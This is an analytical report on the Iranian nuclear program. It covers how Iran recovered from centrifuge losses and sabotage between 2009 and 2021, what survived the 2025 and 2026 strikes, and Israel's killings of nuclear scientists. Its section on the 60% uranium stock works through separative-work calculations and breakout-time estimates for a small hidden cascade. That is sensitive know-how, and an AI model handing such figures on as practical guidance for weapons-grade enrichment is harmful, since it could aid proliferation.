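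The return of advanced centrifuges is a better measure of recovery. Their number began to rise in autumn 2019 and reached a record about a year and a half later, in May 2021, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021). By mid-November 2021 Iran had installed 2,101 of them. Its total enrichment capacity was still no higher than before the deal, but it had left thousands of IR-1s in storage.

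Some of the advanced centrifuges were an older model, the IR-2m, which Iran had used before the deal. The institute thinks Iran had trouble getting the special steel for new IR-2m centrifuges, so many of those it reinstalled had probably come out of storage. Iran also increased its numbers of two other models, the IR-4 and IR-6, beyond earlier levels, which required building new machines.

The deal removed equipment but not knowledge. It does not show what happens to skills that go unused, because Iranian staff kept running thousands of IR-1s and were allowed to test some advanced models. In November 2019 Iran installed seven models that had not been in the enrichment plan it gave the IAEA. They appeared so quickly that the institute suspects development had continued throughout the deal. Iraq's centrifuge engineers, by comparison, had no plant to practice in after 1991.

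### The assembly hall

On July 2, 2020, an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where workers assembled advanced centrifuges. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, judged from satellite images that the damage was probably beyond repair. The hall had opened only in 2018 and could assemble several thousand machines a year.

Iranian officials expected a delay of several months, while outside experts estimated one or two years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020). The outside experts were closer. Iran opened a temporary workshop in April 2021, nine months after the explosion, but it was much smaller than the lost hall. *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) estimates that the workshop could assemble a few hundred to several hundred centrifuges a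 year, based on an official video and the number of centrifuges Iran was installing. An Iranian law had set a target of 1,000 installed IR-6s by late 2021, but Iran had about 545 in late May 2022. Albright and Burkhard attributed the shortfall to the loss of the hall.

Iran decided to build the permanent replacement inside a mountain near Natanz. The Soufan Center, a security research group, took the project as a sign that covert action can achieve little. But the Institute for Science and International Security reported that the tunnels were still under construction in late 2025, more than five years after the explosion.

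Iran accepted some of this delay in exchange for an underground site that would be harder to destroy. A new hall above ground would probably have been quicker. Iran International's *Natanz nuclear site explosion was much more severe than initially reported* noted that the old one had taken about four years to build. Digging also caused unexpected problems. Iran's capacity elsewhere may have recovered sooner, because the temporary workshop was not its only means of assembling centrifuges.

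The explosion did not stop enrichment, because the centrifuges already running did not need the hall. In November 2020 Iran even started a cascade of 174 IR-2ms in the underground plant. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Grows Uranium Stockpile*, Iran had moved this cascade from the pilot plant at Natanz, after telling the IAEA in September that it would build new ones. A shortage of new centrifuges could explain the change of plan, but Iran's reason is not known.

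### The power cut at Natanz

On April 11, 2021, an attack knocked out the main and backup power supplies of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. A sudden loss of power can wreck centrifuges. The attack appeared to have badly damaged about half of the working cascades, and output fell by more than half, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2021).

IAEA inspectors had counted the working cascades eight days earlier and continued to count them afterward:

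| Date in 2021 | IR-1 cascades enriching | IR-2m cascades enriching | IR-4 cascades enriching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3 | 30 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| May 24 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| August 25 | 29 | 5 | 2 | 36 |
| November 13 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

The counts for April 3, August 25 and November 13 come from separate IAEA reports. By these counts, Iran had slightly more cascades running four and a half months after the attack than before it. It may have reached that level earlier, because the table has no count between late May and late August.

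The stored IR-1s probably made this possible. The 15 IR-1 cascades that were idle in May held about 2,500 machines, some of which may have survived. The institute estimated that Iran had 16,000 IR-1s in November 2021, with 6,290 installed. That left about 9,700 in storage, nearly four times as many as Iran would have needed to replace every machine in the idle cascades. Inspectors could not confirm how many spares Iran used because it had cut off their access to the monitoring data in February.

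On April 17, six days after the attack, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. CGTN (2021) reported that Iran presented this as a response to the sabotage. Iran did it without repairing anything, by using two cascades of IR-4s and IR-6s in the pilot plant, which was in a different building above ground. It fed them uranium already enriched to as much as 5%, so most of the enrichment work had been done before the attack.

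The work took some skill, since Iran had more experience with the IR-1 and IR-2m than with the centrifuges it used. Iran reported that the first product was 55.3% uranium-235. By May 22 it had made only about 2.4 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. The attack cut Iran's total output for several months, but it also gave the government a reason, or an excuse, to use an ability it already had.

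### The workshop at Karaj

On June 23, 2021, another apparent act of sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. The workshop made rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints that connect the tubes in longer centrifuges. Both are difficult to make, so losing the workshop could have delayed the whole program.

Western diplomats said production resumed in late August, after a halt of about two months (Norman 2021, *Iran Resumes Production Of Advanced Nuclear Program Parts, Diplomats Say*). By mid-November the workshop had made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges. The diplomats said Iran had installed these machines at Fordow, and on November 9 IAEA inspectors counted 166 IR-6s in a new cascade there.

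The inspectors could not check the workshop itself. The attack had destroyed one of their four cameras and badly damaged another, and Iran refused to let them install new ones until December. Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras, which Grossi called impossible. So it is unclear when, or whether, the workshop returned to its earlier rate of production.

In April 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it had moved all the machines for making rotor tubes and bellows from Karaj to Natanz, and that they would start operating there on April 13. If these were the original machines, the sabotage had left the workshop's most valuable equipment intact or repairable. Destroying that equipment would have forced Iran to find or make new machine tools under sanctions.

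### An irreversible gain?

By late 2021, the Institute for Science and International Security was arguing that what Iran had learned about advanced centrifuges could not be "reversed or erased." A new deal could remove the machines, but Iranian engineers would still know how to build and run them. The institute concluded that the only real way to limit this knowledge was to stop research and development completely.

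Better centrifuges also reduce how much equipment a state has to rebuild. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which account for both the amount of uranium and how far it is enriched. The institute estimated that each IR-1 in a full cascade performs 0.5 to 1 unit a year, compared with 3.3 for an IR-4, 3.67 for an IR-2m and about 5.25 for an IR-6. The 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz would therefore perform 2,530 to 5,060 units a year. About 480 to 960 IR-6s could do the same work.

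A site with fewer machines needs less floor space, so it is easier to hide or put underground. The institute calculated that a secret site with about 650 IR-6s could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a month, starting from the uranium enriched to 20% and 60% that Iran had in November 2021. The same site would take much longer starting from natural uranium, so the threat came from the enriched stock as well as the machines.

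The institute's own figures suggest that removing equipment would achieve more than the word "irreversible" can imply. The institute estimated that if a renewed deal let Iran put its advanced centrifuges in storage, Iran would need only five or six months to make enough uranium for a bomb, instead of the original year. It recommended destroying the machines to lengthen that time. Its estimate thus depends heavily on machines that Iran could take back out of storage, not only on the experience that State Department officials had stressed.

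Iran also had not solved every manufacturing problem, despite its knowledge. It struggled to obtain the steel normally used for bellows, so it made them from carbon fiber. Carbon fiber is harder to work with, so Iran kept developing shorter centrifuges that need no bellows. In January 2021 the IAEA found Iran making metal bellows for testing, which it planned to reinforce with carbon fiber. Albright and Burkhard thought in 2022 that the IR-6, Iran's most promising model, might still be under development.

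They also saw progress in the official video. Iranian workshops were much cleaner than they had been between 2003 and 2006, which reduced damage to parts. Iranian engineers had learned from sweat on the rotors to keep parts clean, and doing so had become routine. They would not forget this if a strike destroyed the workshop, but they would need another clean workshop to use what they knew.

Such gains can reasonably be called irreversible in the sense that inspectors cannot take them away. But Iran's experience before June 2025 cannot show whether they would last through ten years without a working plant, because work on advanced centrifuges slowed for only about three years under the deal and never stopped.

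### From one loss to many

The five losses varied greatly in what they left Iran to work with:

| Loss | What Iran could still use | Time to recover | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 IR-1s, 2009–2010 | Idle centrifuges and spares | About a year | The same type |
| Advanced centrifuges removed under the deal, 2016 | Stored machines and working plants | About 18 months from autumn 2019 | More machines, many of better types |
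| Assembly hall, July 2020 | Small workshops and existing cascades | Replacement unfinished after five years | A small workshop, then a planned underground hall |
| Power and cascades at Natanz, April 2021 | Stored IR-1s and a separate pilot plant | At most four and a half months | Mostly the same types |
| Karaj workshop, June 2021 | Apparently most of its machines | Production resumed in about two months | The same machines, moved to Natanz |

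Iran recovered quickly when it had spare centrifuges or usable machine tools. It took much longer to replace the assembly hall, for which it had no equivalent. Most of the experts survived every time, so their survival cannot explain why some recoveries were so much faster than others. The experts still mattered, because they built the temporary workshop and got the cascades running again, and a less experienced staff might have failed at both.

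Every recovery also depended on facilities that the attackers had missed. Workshops make centrifuge parts, assembly halls put them together, and enrichment plants run the finished machines. When an attack damaged one of these, the others kept working or could supply replacements. The strikes that began in June 2025 came much closer to hitting all of them at once, since Iran Watch lists damage to the Karaj workshops, the assembly halls and the enrichment plants at Natanz. Iran's recovery in four and a half months after the power cut is therefore a poor guide to its recovery from those strikes.

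The slow replacement of the assembly hall is a better guide, though Iran still had working component workshops then. If Iran again had a temporary workshop that could assemble 300 centrifuges a year, it would need a little over two years to assemble the 650 IR-6s in the institute's example. It would need longer if it first had to rebuild the workshops that make rotors and bellows. Iran could become dangerous again without restoring everything it had lost, but each step in the process would have to work at some scale.

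This estimate could be far too long if Iran has a hidden stock of finished centrifuges or parts. After February 2021 Iran stopped declaring how many rotor tubes and bellows it made, and the IAEA could no longer match Iran's earlier declarations to its stock. If Iran already had enough assembled centrifuges, it would mainly need a secure building, power, uranium and staff who knew how to run the machines.

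## What survived the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026?

Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, so outsiders rely heavily on satellite images. These show roofs, roads and tunnel entrances, but not the machines, uranium and people inside. As a result, outsiders know much more about some of the five stocks than about others.

### Two rounds of attacks

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day and continued until June 24, according to the Persian text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The United States joined in on June 22. It dropped twelve of its largest bombs on Fordow, apparently aiming at the ventilation shafts, and two on the underground plant at Natanz, according to *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear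 Program*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. American and Israeli strikes also hit more than two dozen buildings at Isfahan, where Iran turned yellowcake into gas for its centrifuges and could turn the gas into metal.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 they had visited many of the sites that had not been bombed, but that Iran had not let them into the bombed ones. An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out procedures for inspecting every declared site, but Iran declared it void on November 20.

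Nuclear sites were a minor target in the wider war that Israel and the United States began on February 28, 2026. About three weeks in, Grossi called the strikes on them "relatively marginal" given the scale of the war, according to CBS News' *IAEA chief says "major issues" with Iran's nuclear program could linger*. Most of the known damage to the program therefore dates from June 2025, although the attackers hit Natanz in both years.

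The new war also stopped the remaining inspections except at the Bushehr power plant, the only site the IAEA has inspected since February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites* reported that by June, Iran and the United States were discussing extending a ceasefire. They had agreed on a memorandum of understanding by early July, but later that month President Trump threatened to bomb another nuclear site, and in October he was still considering new strikes.

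### Buildings and tunnels

Outsiders know more about the facilities than about the other stocks. Iran's known enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow are destroyed or badly damaged. CSIS's images from the weeks after the June strikes show Iranian crews filling craters at Fordow and clearing roads at Isfahan, but no sign that enrichment had resumed. Underground damage is harder to judge because analysts have to infer it from the craters and what they know about the bombs.

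The loss of the conversion facilities at Isfahan may matter as much as the loss of the enrichment halls. A state that can enrich uranium but not convert it can't make the gas that centrifuges need or the metal that a bomb needs. CSIS thinks the strikes probably destroyed Iran's ability to make the metal. Citrinowicz (2026), in *Significant achievements*, writes that they destroyed the conversion line. However, a small laboratory could handle enough metal for one bomb, and it would be much easier to hide than the plant that supplied thousands of centrifuges.

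The condition of two other sites is much less certain. Iran told the IAEA on June 12, 2025, that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers targeted, but that the agency does not know exactly where it is, what condition it is in or whether it holds nuclear material. CSIS reported that the plant had been about to start operating.

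The other site is Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers from Natanz, where Iran has been building the underground replacement for its lost assembly hall. Both rounds of attacks left the site untouched, according to Ynetnews. Since 2021, Iran has described it as a centrifuge factory. Western intelligence agencies suspect that Iran is also building a secret enrichment plant there, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026).

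Work at Pickaxe Mountain has sped up since the strikes. CSIS found that Iran put a security wall around the site and extended two of the tunnel entrances between late June and late September 2025. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed in December that Iran was still using the site. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction in 2026 than at any earlier point.

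That study combined six years of satellite radar with photographs and distinguished a first phase of digging until April 2024, a quieter phase until January 2026, and heavy use of all the site's roads since then. Crews have also been removing the heaps of excavated rock, which usually means that most of the digging is done and construction inside is starting. But OKDiario's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado* points out that the images cannot show whether there are centrifuges in the tunnels.

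### Centrifuges

Before the strikes, Iran had about 20,000 centrifuges at its three main sites. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that almost none are left to monitor. It does not explain how anyone counted machines in wrecked or buried halls, but the estimate is plausible because a power cut alone appears to have disabled thousands of centrifuges at Natanz in 2021.

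Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it keeps elsewhere. The IAEA had no reliable inventory even before the bombing. CSIS did not know how large the remaining stock was or where Iran kept it. Citrinowicz, an Israeli researcher, writes that Iran still has centrifuges but gives no number.

Israeli intelligence reportedly believes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards have moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain. OKDiario dates the move to the autumn of 2025. The claim is public only through press reports of what unnamed officials believe, and Israel has an interest in persuading the United States to attack the site. It may still be true, because a deep tunnel that nobody has bombed is an obvious place to put centrifuges.

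A few hundred surviving centrifuges would matter much more than they would have fifteen years ago, because of the uranium Iran had already enriched.

### The uranium

The IAEA estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. By the agency's yardstick, about 42 kilograms of this material, containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, is theoretically enough for one weapon if Iran enriches it further to 90%. The stockpile would therefore be enough for about ten weapons. This is a rough estimate, because a skilled designer might need less uranium, while an inexperienced one might need more and waste some making the parts.

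A standard formula gives the work needed to enrich this stock. Each batch of uranium is assigned a value equal to its mass times *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), where *x* is the fraction that is uranium-235. The work, in separative work units, is the total value of everything that comes out of the centrifuges, including the waste, minus the total value of what went in.

Making 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% takes about 6,100 kilograms of natural uranium and 5,270 units of enrichment work, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Turning those 42 kilograms into 24 kilograms at 90%, plus 18 kilograms at 20% that can be enriched again, takes only about 54 more units. So about 99% of the enrichment work needed to reach 90% is already done at 60%.

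The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that an IR-6 centrifuge performs about 5.25 separative work units a year. At that rate, a single cascade of 174 could do the remaining work for one weapon in about three weeks, compared with almost six years if it started from natural uranium. Real cascades perform worse, and a new one takes time to install and test, but starting from natural uranium would still take far longer.

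Enriched uranium therefore stores past enrichment work, while know-how does not. Without the 60% stock, even experienced engineers would need machines to do all 5,270 units of work again. The stock also does not fade as skills do, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. However, it can be taken away. A deal under which Iran shipped out or diluted the stock would undo years of enrichment within months but leave the engineers' skills as they were.

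It is unclear how much of the uranium Iran can reach. Grossi said in March 2026 that much of it was probably still under rubble, and in June that the "widespread impression" was that it remained near the new Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. CSIS said Iran may have scattered it among several places. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is for a single day in June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location.

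*IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that satellites have since recorded vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels. This is weak evidence of enrichment, because crews may have been sealing the tunnels, guarding them or moving the cylinders somewhere safer. When Grossi reported movement near the stock in October 2025, he added that it did "not imply that there is activity on enrichment" (The Jerusalem Post).

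Even if Iran has the uranium, it would need several more steps to make a bomb. The stock is a corrosive, toxic gas in cylinders, and Grossi thought even American forces would find it very hard to remove. Iran would have to recover the cylinders, enrich the gas further, convert it to metal and finish a weapon. It could skip the enrichment, since 60% uranium can explode, but CSIS thinks Iran is unlikely to do so because the device would be inefficient and too large for a missile.

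### Documents and people

Outsiders know least about the documents. CSIS's assessment covers buildings, centrifuges, uranium and scientists, but does not mention drawings, test records or software. The bombs may have burned any documents in the buildings they hit, but that matters only if Iran had no copies elsewhere. Israel's theft of the Tehran archive in 2018 gave Iran a good reason to make copies, but we don't know whether it did.

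More is known about the people, though mainly about those who died. Israel killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists in June 2025, according to an Israeli ambassador cited by CSIS. CSIS thinks their deaths could lengthen Iran's timetable and that qualified staff are becoming scarce. But Citrinowicz argues that Iran has a deep scientific base and that nuclear weapons technology is mature. Neither says how many specialists remain, so it is hard to say who is right.

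The survivors have probably not lost much skill yet. By November 2026 they had gone seventeen months without a known enrichment plant to work in, whereas Iraq's engineers went twelve years without one. Some may still be practicing if Pickaxe Mountain is a centrifuge factory, as Iran says.

Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), an opinion article from Iran's state broadcaster, argues that force cannot erase the country's "institutionalized scientific knowledge" and that this knowledge ensures the nuclear program will survive and thrive. The word "institutionalized" implies that the knowledge belongs to organizations that can train new scientists as others are lost. This is believable after decades of enrichment, but only Iran can check it. Even if it is true, knowledge alone does not ensure the program's survival, because a well-trained institution still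 needs centrifuges.

### "You cannot unlearn what you've learned"

In his March interview with CBS, Grossi gave the best-known version of the argument that know-how survives bombing. "You cannot unlearn what you've learned," he said. He called the centrifuge a "sophisticated washing machine," presumably meaning that a country with a reasonable industrial base can build more. He noted that the 2015 deal was based on "very primitive" Iranian machines, whereas Iran could now make advanced ones. He concluded that it would be "very possible to reconstruct" the enrichment program.

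His maxim is a safe assumption for the nine months between the June strikes and the interview, although taken literally it is wrong, since the United States forgot how to make Fogbank. His claim about Iran's industrial ability to rebuild is weaker, because his inspectors had not seen the bombed sites.

The day before Grossi's interview, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, gave the Senate a very different account. She wrote that the June strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability since. CBS News reported that the entrances to the bombed underground sites were buried and sealed with cement.

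Grossi and Gabbard disagree less than their words suggest, since Grossi also said that the IAEA had seen no major rebuilding before the war. Gabbard's word "obliterated" is somewhat suspect because it matched the president's. Her statement that Iran was not rebuilding is more credible because it weakened the administration's case for a war it had just started.

Estimates of the delay also vary with what they measure. In a leaked, low-confidence assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the June strikes had a limited effect, while former CIA director David Petraeus concluded that they did significant damage. Citrinowicz thinks they set the program back several years, but that a small hidden plant could produce weapons-grade uranium within months. Both can be true because restoring an industry of 20,000 centrifuges is a much bigger job than running a few cascades on uranium already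 enriched to 60%. Grossi said he was "very skeptical" of all such figures.

On October 27, 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* noted that this agreed with Gabbard's testimony and weakened Trump's argument for the war. But Grossi's statement covered only damaged facilities, which excludes Pickaxe Mountain. He also warned that seeing no repairs was no substitute for access, and the IAEA cannot verify whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium, according to Fakti's *IAEA*.

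Citrinowicz wrote in February that Iran was beginning to repair damaged sites. He may have meant work like filling craters and clearing roads, which CSIS saw in 2025 and which makes a site safer but no closer to enriching uranium.

The IAEA's next report, on November 13, was more pessimistic. Without more cooperation, the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's inability to check this does not mean that it has found a diversion. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported.

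In late November, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security pointed to another large underground site, near Behjatabad. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) places it about 62 kilometers from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Work there started in December 2025 and continued through the war. *Satellite images reveal mysterious facility in Iran* (Israel National News) reports that the layout resembles Iranian missile bases and that the institute found no direct evidence of enrichment infrastructure but would not rule out a nuclear purpose. The site is better evidence of how much Iran can still build than of what it is doing with its uranium.

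### Why has Iran not repaired the bombed sites?

The lack of repairs would be evidence against the value of know-how only if Iran had tried to rebuild and failed. There are at least four other explanations, and several could be true at once.

Iran may be unable to rebuild. It has lost enrichment halls, conversion equipment, workshops and senior scientists, and CSIS doubted that it could restore the program to its former scale without foreign help. It still has construction crews, which are building at Pickaxe Mountain and have started a complex at Behjatabad that may cover nearly 50 square kilometers. Any shortage is more likely to be of specialized equipment and materials. It is also too early to conclude much from slow progress, because the second war began only eight months after the June strikes ended. After the explosion of 2020, Iran needed nine months to open even a small temporary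 workshop, with the rest of its program intact.

Iran's leaders may have decided not to rebuild, or to rebuild elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post's analysis cites significant evidence that Iran has abandoned the old sites, and argues that new ones would make more sense. The leaders may also have decided to stop enriching altogether. CSIS pointed to a severe drought, the risk of unrest and the danger to oil exports as reasons to avoid an expensive program that would isolate the country further. Before the first strikes, US intelligence had judged that Iran was not building a weapon. But Citrinowicz warns that the attacks may have strengthened those in Tehran who want one. The second war also killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so evidence about the old leadership's intentions may be out of date.

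Fear of another strike would explain why Iran is digging into mountains while leaving Natanz and Fordow alone. A rebuilt hall at a known site would be an easy target, with centrifuges that would be hard to replace again. This fear seems to have affected where Iran builds more than whether it builds, since the surge of activity at Pickaxe Mountain continued into August after Trump threatened the site on July 21.

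Bargaining is a weaker explanation. Iran had held talks with the United States before the February attack and was negotiating again by June. According to The Jerusalem Post's analysis, its main concession was to give up or dilute its 60% uranium. Repairing an enrichment plant could have wrecked those talks. But Iran also left the bombed sites alone in the summer of 2025, when CSIS thought diplomacy had almost broken down. It also built faster at Pickaxe Mountain while negotiating, so if it was holding back to protect the talks, it did so selectively. FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) argues that this work breaks the memorandum, although FDD is not neutral, as it favors pressure on Iran.

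Iran may be rebuilding in secret. It has a declared enrichment plant that inspectors cannot locate, a store of uranium that they cannot check, and a deep site that it will not let them enter. This secrecy would help Iran hide a program, but it would also help protect what is left from attack, since an enemy could use a list of surviving equipment given to inspectors to choose targets. Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of providing a justification for the first bombing. In 2002, American analysts treated Iraq's lack of openness as a sign of a hidden program that did not exist, and analysts could make the same mistake about Iran.

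For the bombed sites, the best explanation is probably fear combined with a decision to build elsewhere, because it fits both the abandoned halls and the busy tunnels. Whether those tunnels will hold centrifuges is a separate question, and images of the surface can't answer it. Other kinds of evidence could help to separate the five explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
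|---|---|---|
| Inability | Failed centrifuge tests, or urgent attempts to buy machine tools and carbon fiber | A working production line for rotors |
| Choice | Orders to move enrichment staff to other work, and a halt at Pickaxe Mountain | New orders for centrifuge parts |
| Fear of a strike | Repairs that begin once Iran has a credible promise of no attack | No repairs even after such a promise |
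| Bargaining | Repairs that begin when talks collapse | The same behavior with and without talks |
| Concealment | Fresh uranium particles at an undeclared site, or unexplained gaps in the uranium stock | Inspectors account for all the uranium and find only empty tunnels |

Some of this evidence would be ambiguous. Missing cylinders, for instance, could have gone to a secret enrichment plant or just to a safer storeroom, so inspectors would need to find them and measure what is inside. The IAEA's board has asked for regular reports on the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of the uranium, and on Iran's stock of centrifuges. A full inventory would do much to establish whether Iran is hiding a program, but it would not show whether the government is unable to rebuild or is waiting. To learn that, outsiders would have to see Iran try to rebuild. If a future agreement allowed limited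 enrichment and removed the threat of attack, the speed at which Iranian engineers got new cascades running would be the first direct measure of how useful their surviving know-how is.

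## Can know-how be destroyed by killing scientists and seizing documents?

Air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites left most of its specialists alive, so Israel also attacked the specialists. It killed a group of senior scientists in their homes on the first night of the June 2025 war, and Israeli and American strikes killed more in 2026. Israel had already taken Iran's nuclear weapons archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The killings removed experience that Iran will find hard to replace, mostly in weapon design. They had much less effect on the larger workforce that enriches uranium. Estimates of the resulting delay range from a few months to several years.

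### Why attack people?

A state with enough money can replace a centrifuge hall, but a weapons designer takes about ten years to train, and a program may have only a few. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, an essay by the defense analyst Dino Garner, reports that Israeli intelligence officials therefore considered the scientists the most important targets of the June 2025 strikes. Israeli intelligence had concluded that "possibly fewer than forty" Iranians knew how to combine all the steps needed to turn enriched uranium into a weapon.

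Secrecy may have concentrated the knowledge further. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* argues that, because of fear of leaks, probably only a few people in the program were allowed to learn how all the parts worked together. Albright, the institute's head, accepts that bombs cannot destroy knowledge, but he said in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* that "know-how certainly can be destroyed." He seems to use "know-how" to mean only tacit knowledge.

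Israel also wanted to frighten the survivors. During the June war it used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) cites an Israeli security source who gave a still broader list of targets: scientists, libraries, archives, chemical laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them."

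This case depends on how few people held the critical knowledge, and the evidence for that is thin. Garner puts the number at fewer than forty in one place and "perhaps a dozen" in another. The Institute said only that a few people likely held the full knowledge, but Garner presents this as a finding. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because they do not know what the survivors know.

### The killings of 2010 to 2020

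Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, by Garner's count, and wounded a fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who later ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. One of the dead, the physicist Majid Shahriari, was "in charge of one of the great projects" at the organization, according to its head at the time, quoted in RANE's *Update on the Tehran Attacks Targeting Scientists* (2010). Another, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, was 32 and managed a department at the Natanz enrichment plant, according to Yurman's *Covert bombing kills another Iranian nuclear scientist* (2012). Iran blamed Israel and the United States for his death.

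In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. He had led the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons effort until 2003, and then founded SPND, a defense research organization that Western governments regard as the plan's successor.

Counts of scientists killed before June 2025 vary. The Institute counts six, while Jordan and Whitlark, in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, count ten since 2007. Some of the uncertainty concerns a physicist from Isfahan who died in unclear circumstances in January 2007. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Overview* warned that news reports of such deaths were murky and sometimes probably wrong.

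Analysts also disagree about what Fakhrizadeh's death achieved. Garner writes that it removed the one man who understood how every component fit together. The Bulletin cited a Washington Post report that the death would have little effect on Iran's current program. Lova Rinel, a French analyst, told the Associated Press that the killing delayed the program but "they still have a program. So it doesn't work." Iran began enriching uranium to 60% less than five months later, but this is weak evidence of how much his death mattered, because Fakhrizadeh's field was weaponization.

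### How many died in 2025 and 2026?

Israel planned its June 2025 attack so that no scientist could warn another. Al Majalla reports that Israeli intelligence had chosen ten scientists as targets by November 2024 and tracked their addresses and routines for months. Earlier assassins had usually attacked scientists in their cars, so the men apparently thought they were safe at home. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in Jewish World Review, found that Israeli analysts had cut a list of the 100 most important nuclear scientists to roughly a dozen.

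The published counts cover different groups of people. The Israeli military named nine scientists the day after the first strikes, according to JNS's *Israeli strikes slay nine senior Iranian nuclear experts*. The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia* reported that Israeli television added a tenth, killed shortly after the others. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had been killed, in an interview carried in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The highest figure comes from Britain's Telegraph, as cited in Dnevni avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*.

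| Count for June 2025 | Reported by | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | JNS | Senior scientists killed in the opening attack |
| 10 | The Times of Israel | The same nine and one more that night |
| 11 | Institute for Science and International Security | The Israeli military's list for the whole war |
| At least 14 | Arab News | Physicists and nuclear engineers, according to the ambassador |
| 19 | Institute for Science and International Security | The military's eleven and eight people named in Iranian media |
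| More than 30 | Dnevni avaz | "Researchers," with no list of names |

The eleven are the best documented. The Institute found no link between the other eight and SPND or the Amad Plan, though it had little information about them. One was an antenna specialist. Another worked on artificial intelligence and may have died only because a building across from his home exploded. A third was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. Using 19 or 30 as a measure of lost bomb-making skill would therefore exaggerate the damage.

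The 2026 toll is less clear. The first strikes in late February killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND. On March 28, an air strike in the western city of Borujerd killed Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, and members of his family. He had survived a June 2025 attack that killed his wife, and Iranian media called him "an ordinary citizen," according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). Salem and Shalev also describe the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, a younger scientist. Public records show little more about him than a few papers and several years as a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering. Garner says the two campaigns killed "dozens" of nuclear weapons scientists but doesn't list them.

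### What the dead scientists knew

The Institute studied the eleven men's careers and identified these specialties. Several men had more than one.

| Specialty | Number of the eleven |
|---|---|
| Explosives, including firing them at many points at once | 6 |
| Neutron initiators | 4 |
| Instruments for testing weapon components | 4 |
| Computer codes and simulation | At least 3 |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 |
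| Theory of gas centrifuges | 2 |
| Buying equipment abroad | 2 |
| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 |

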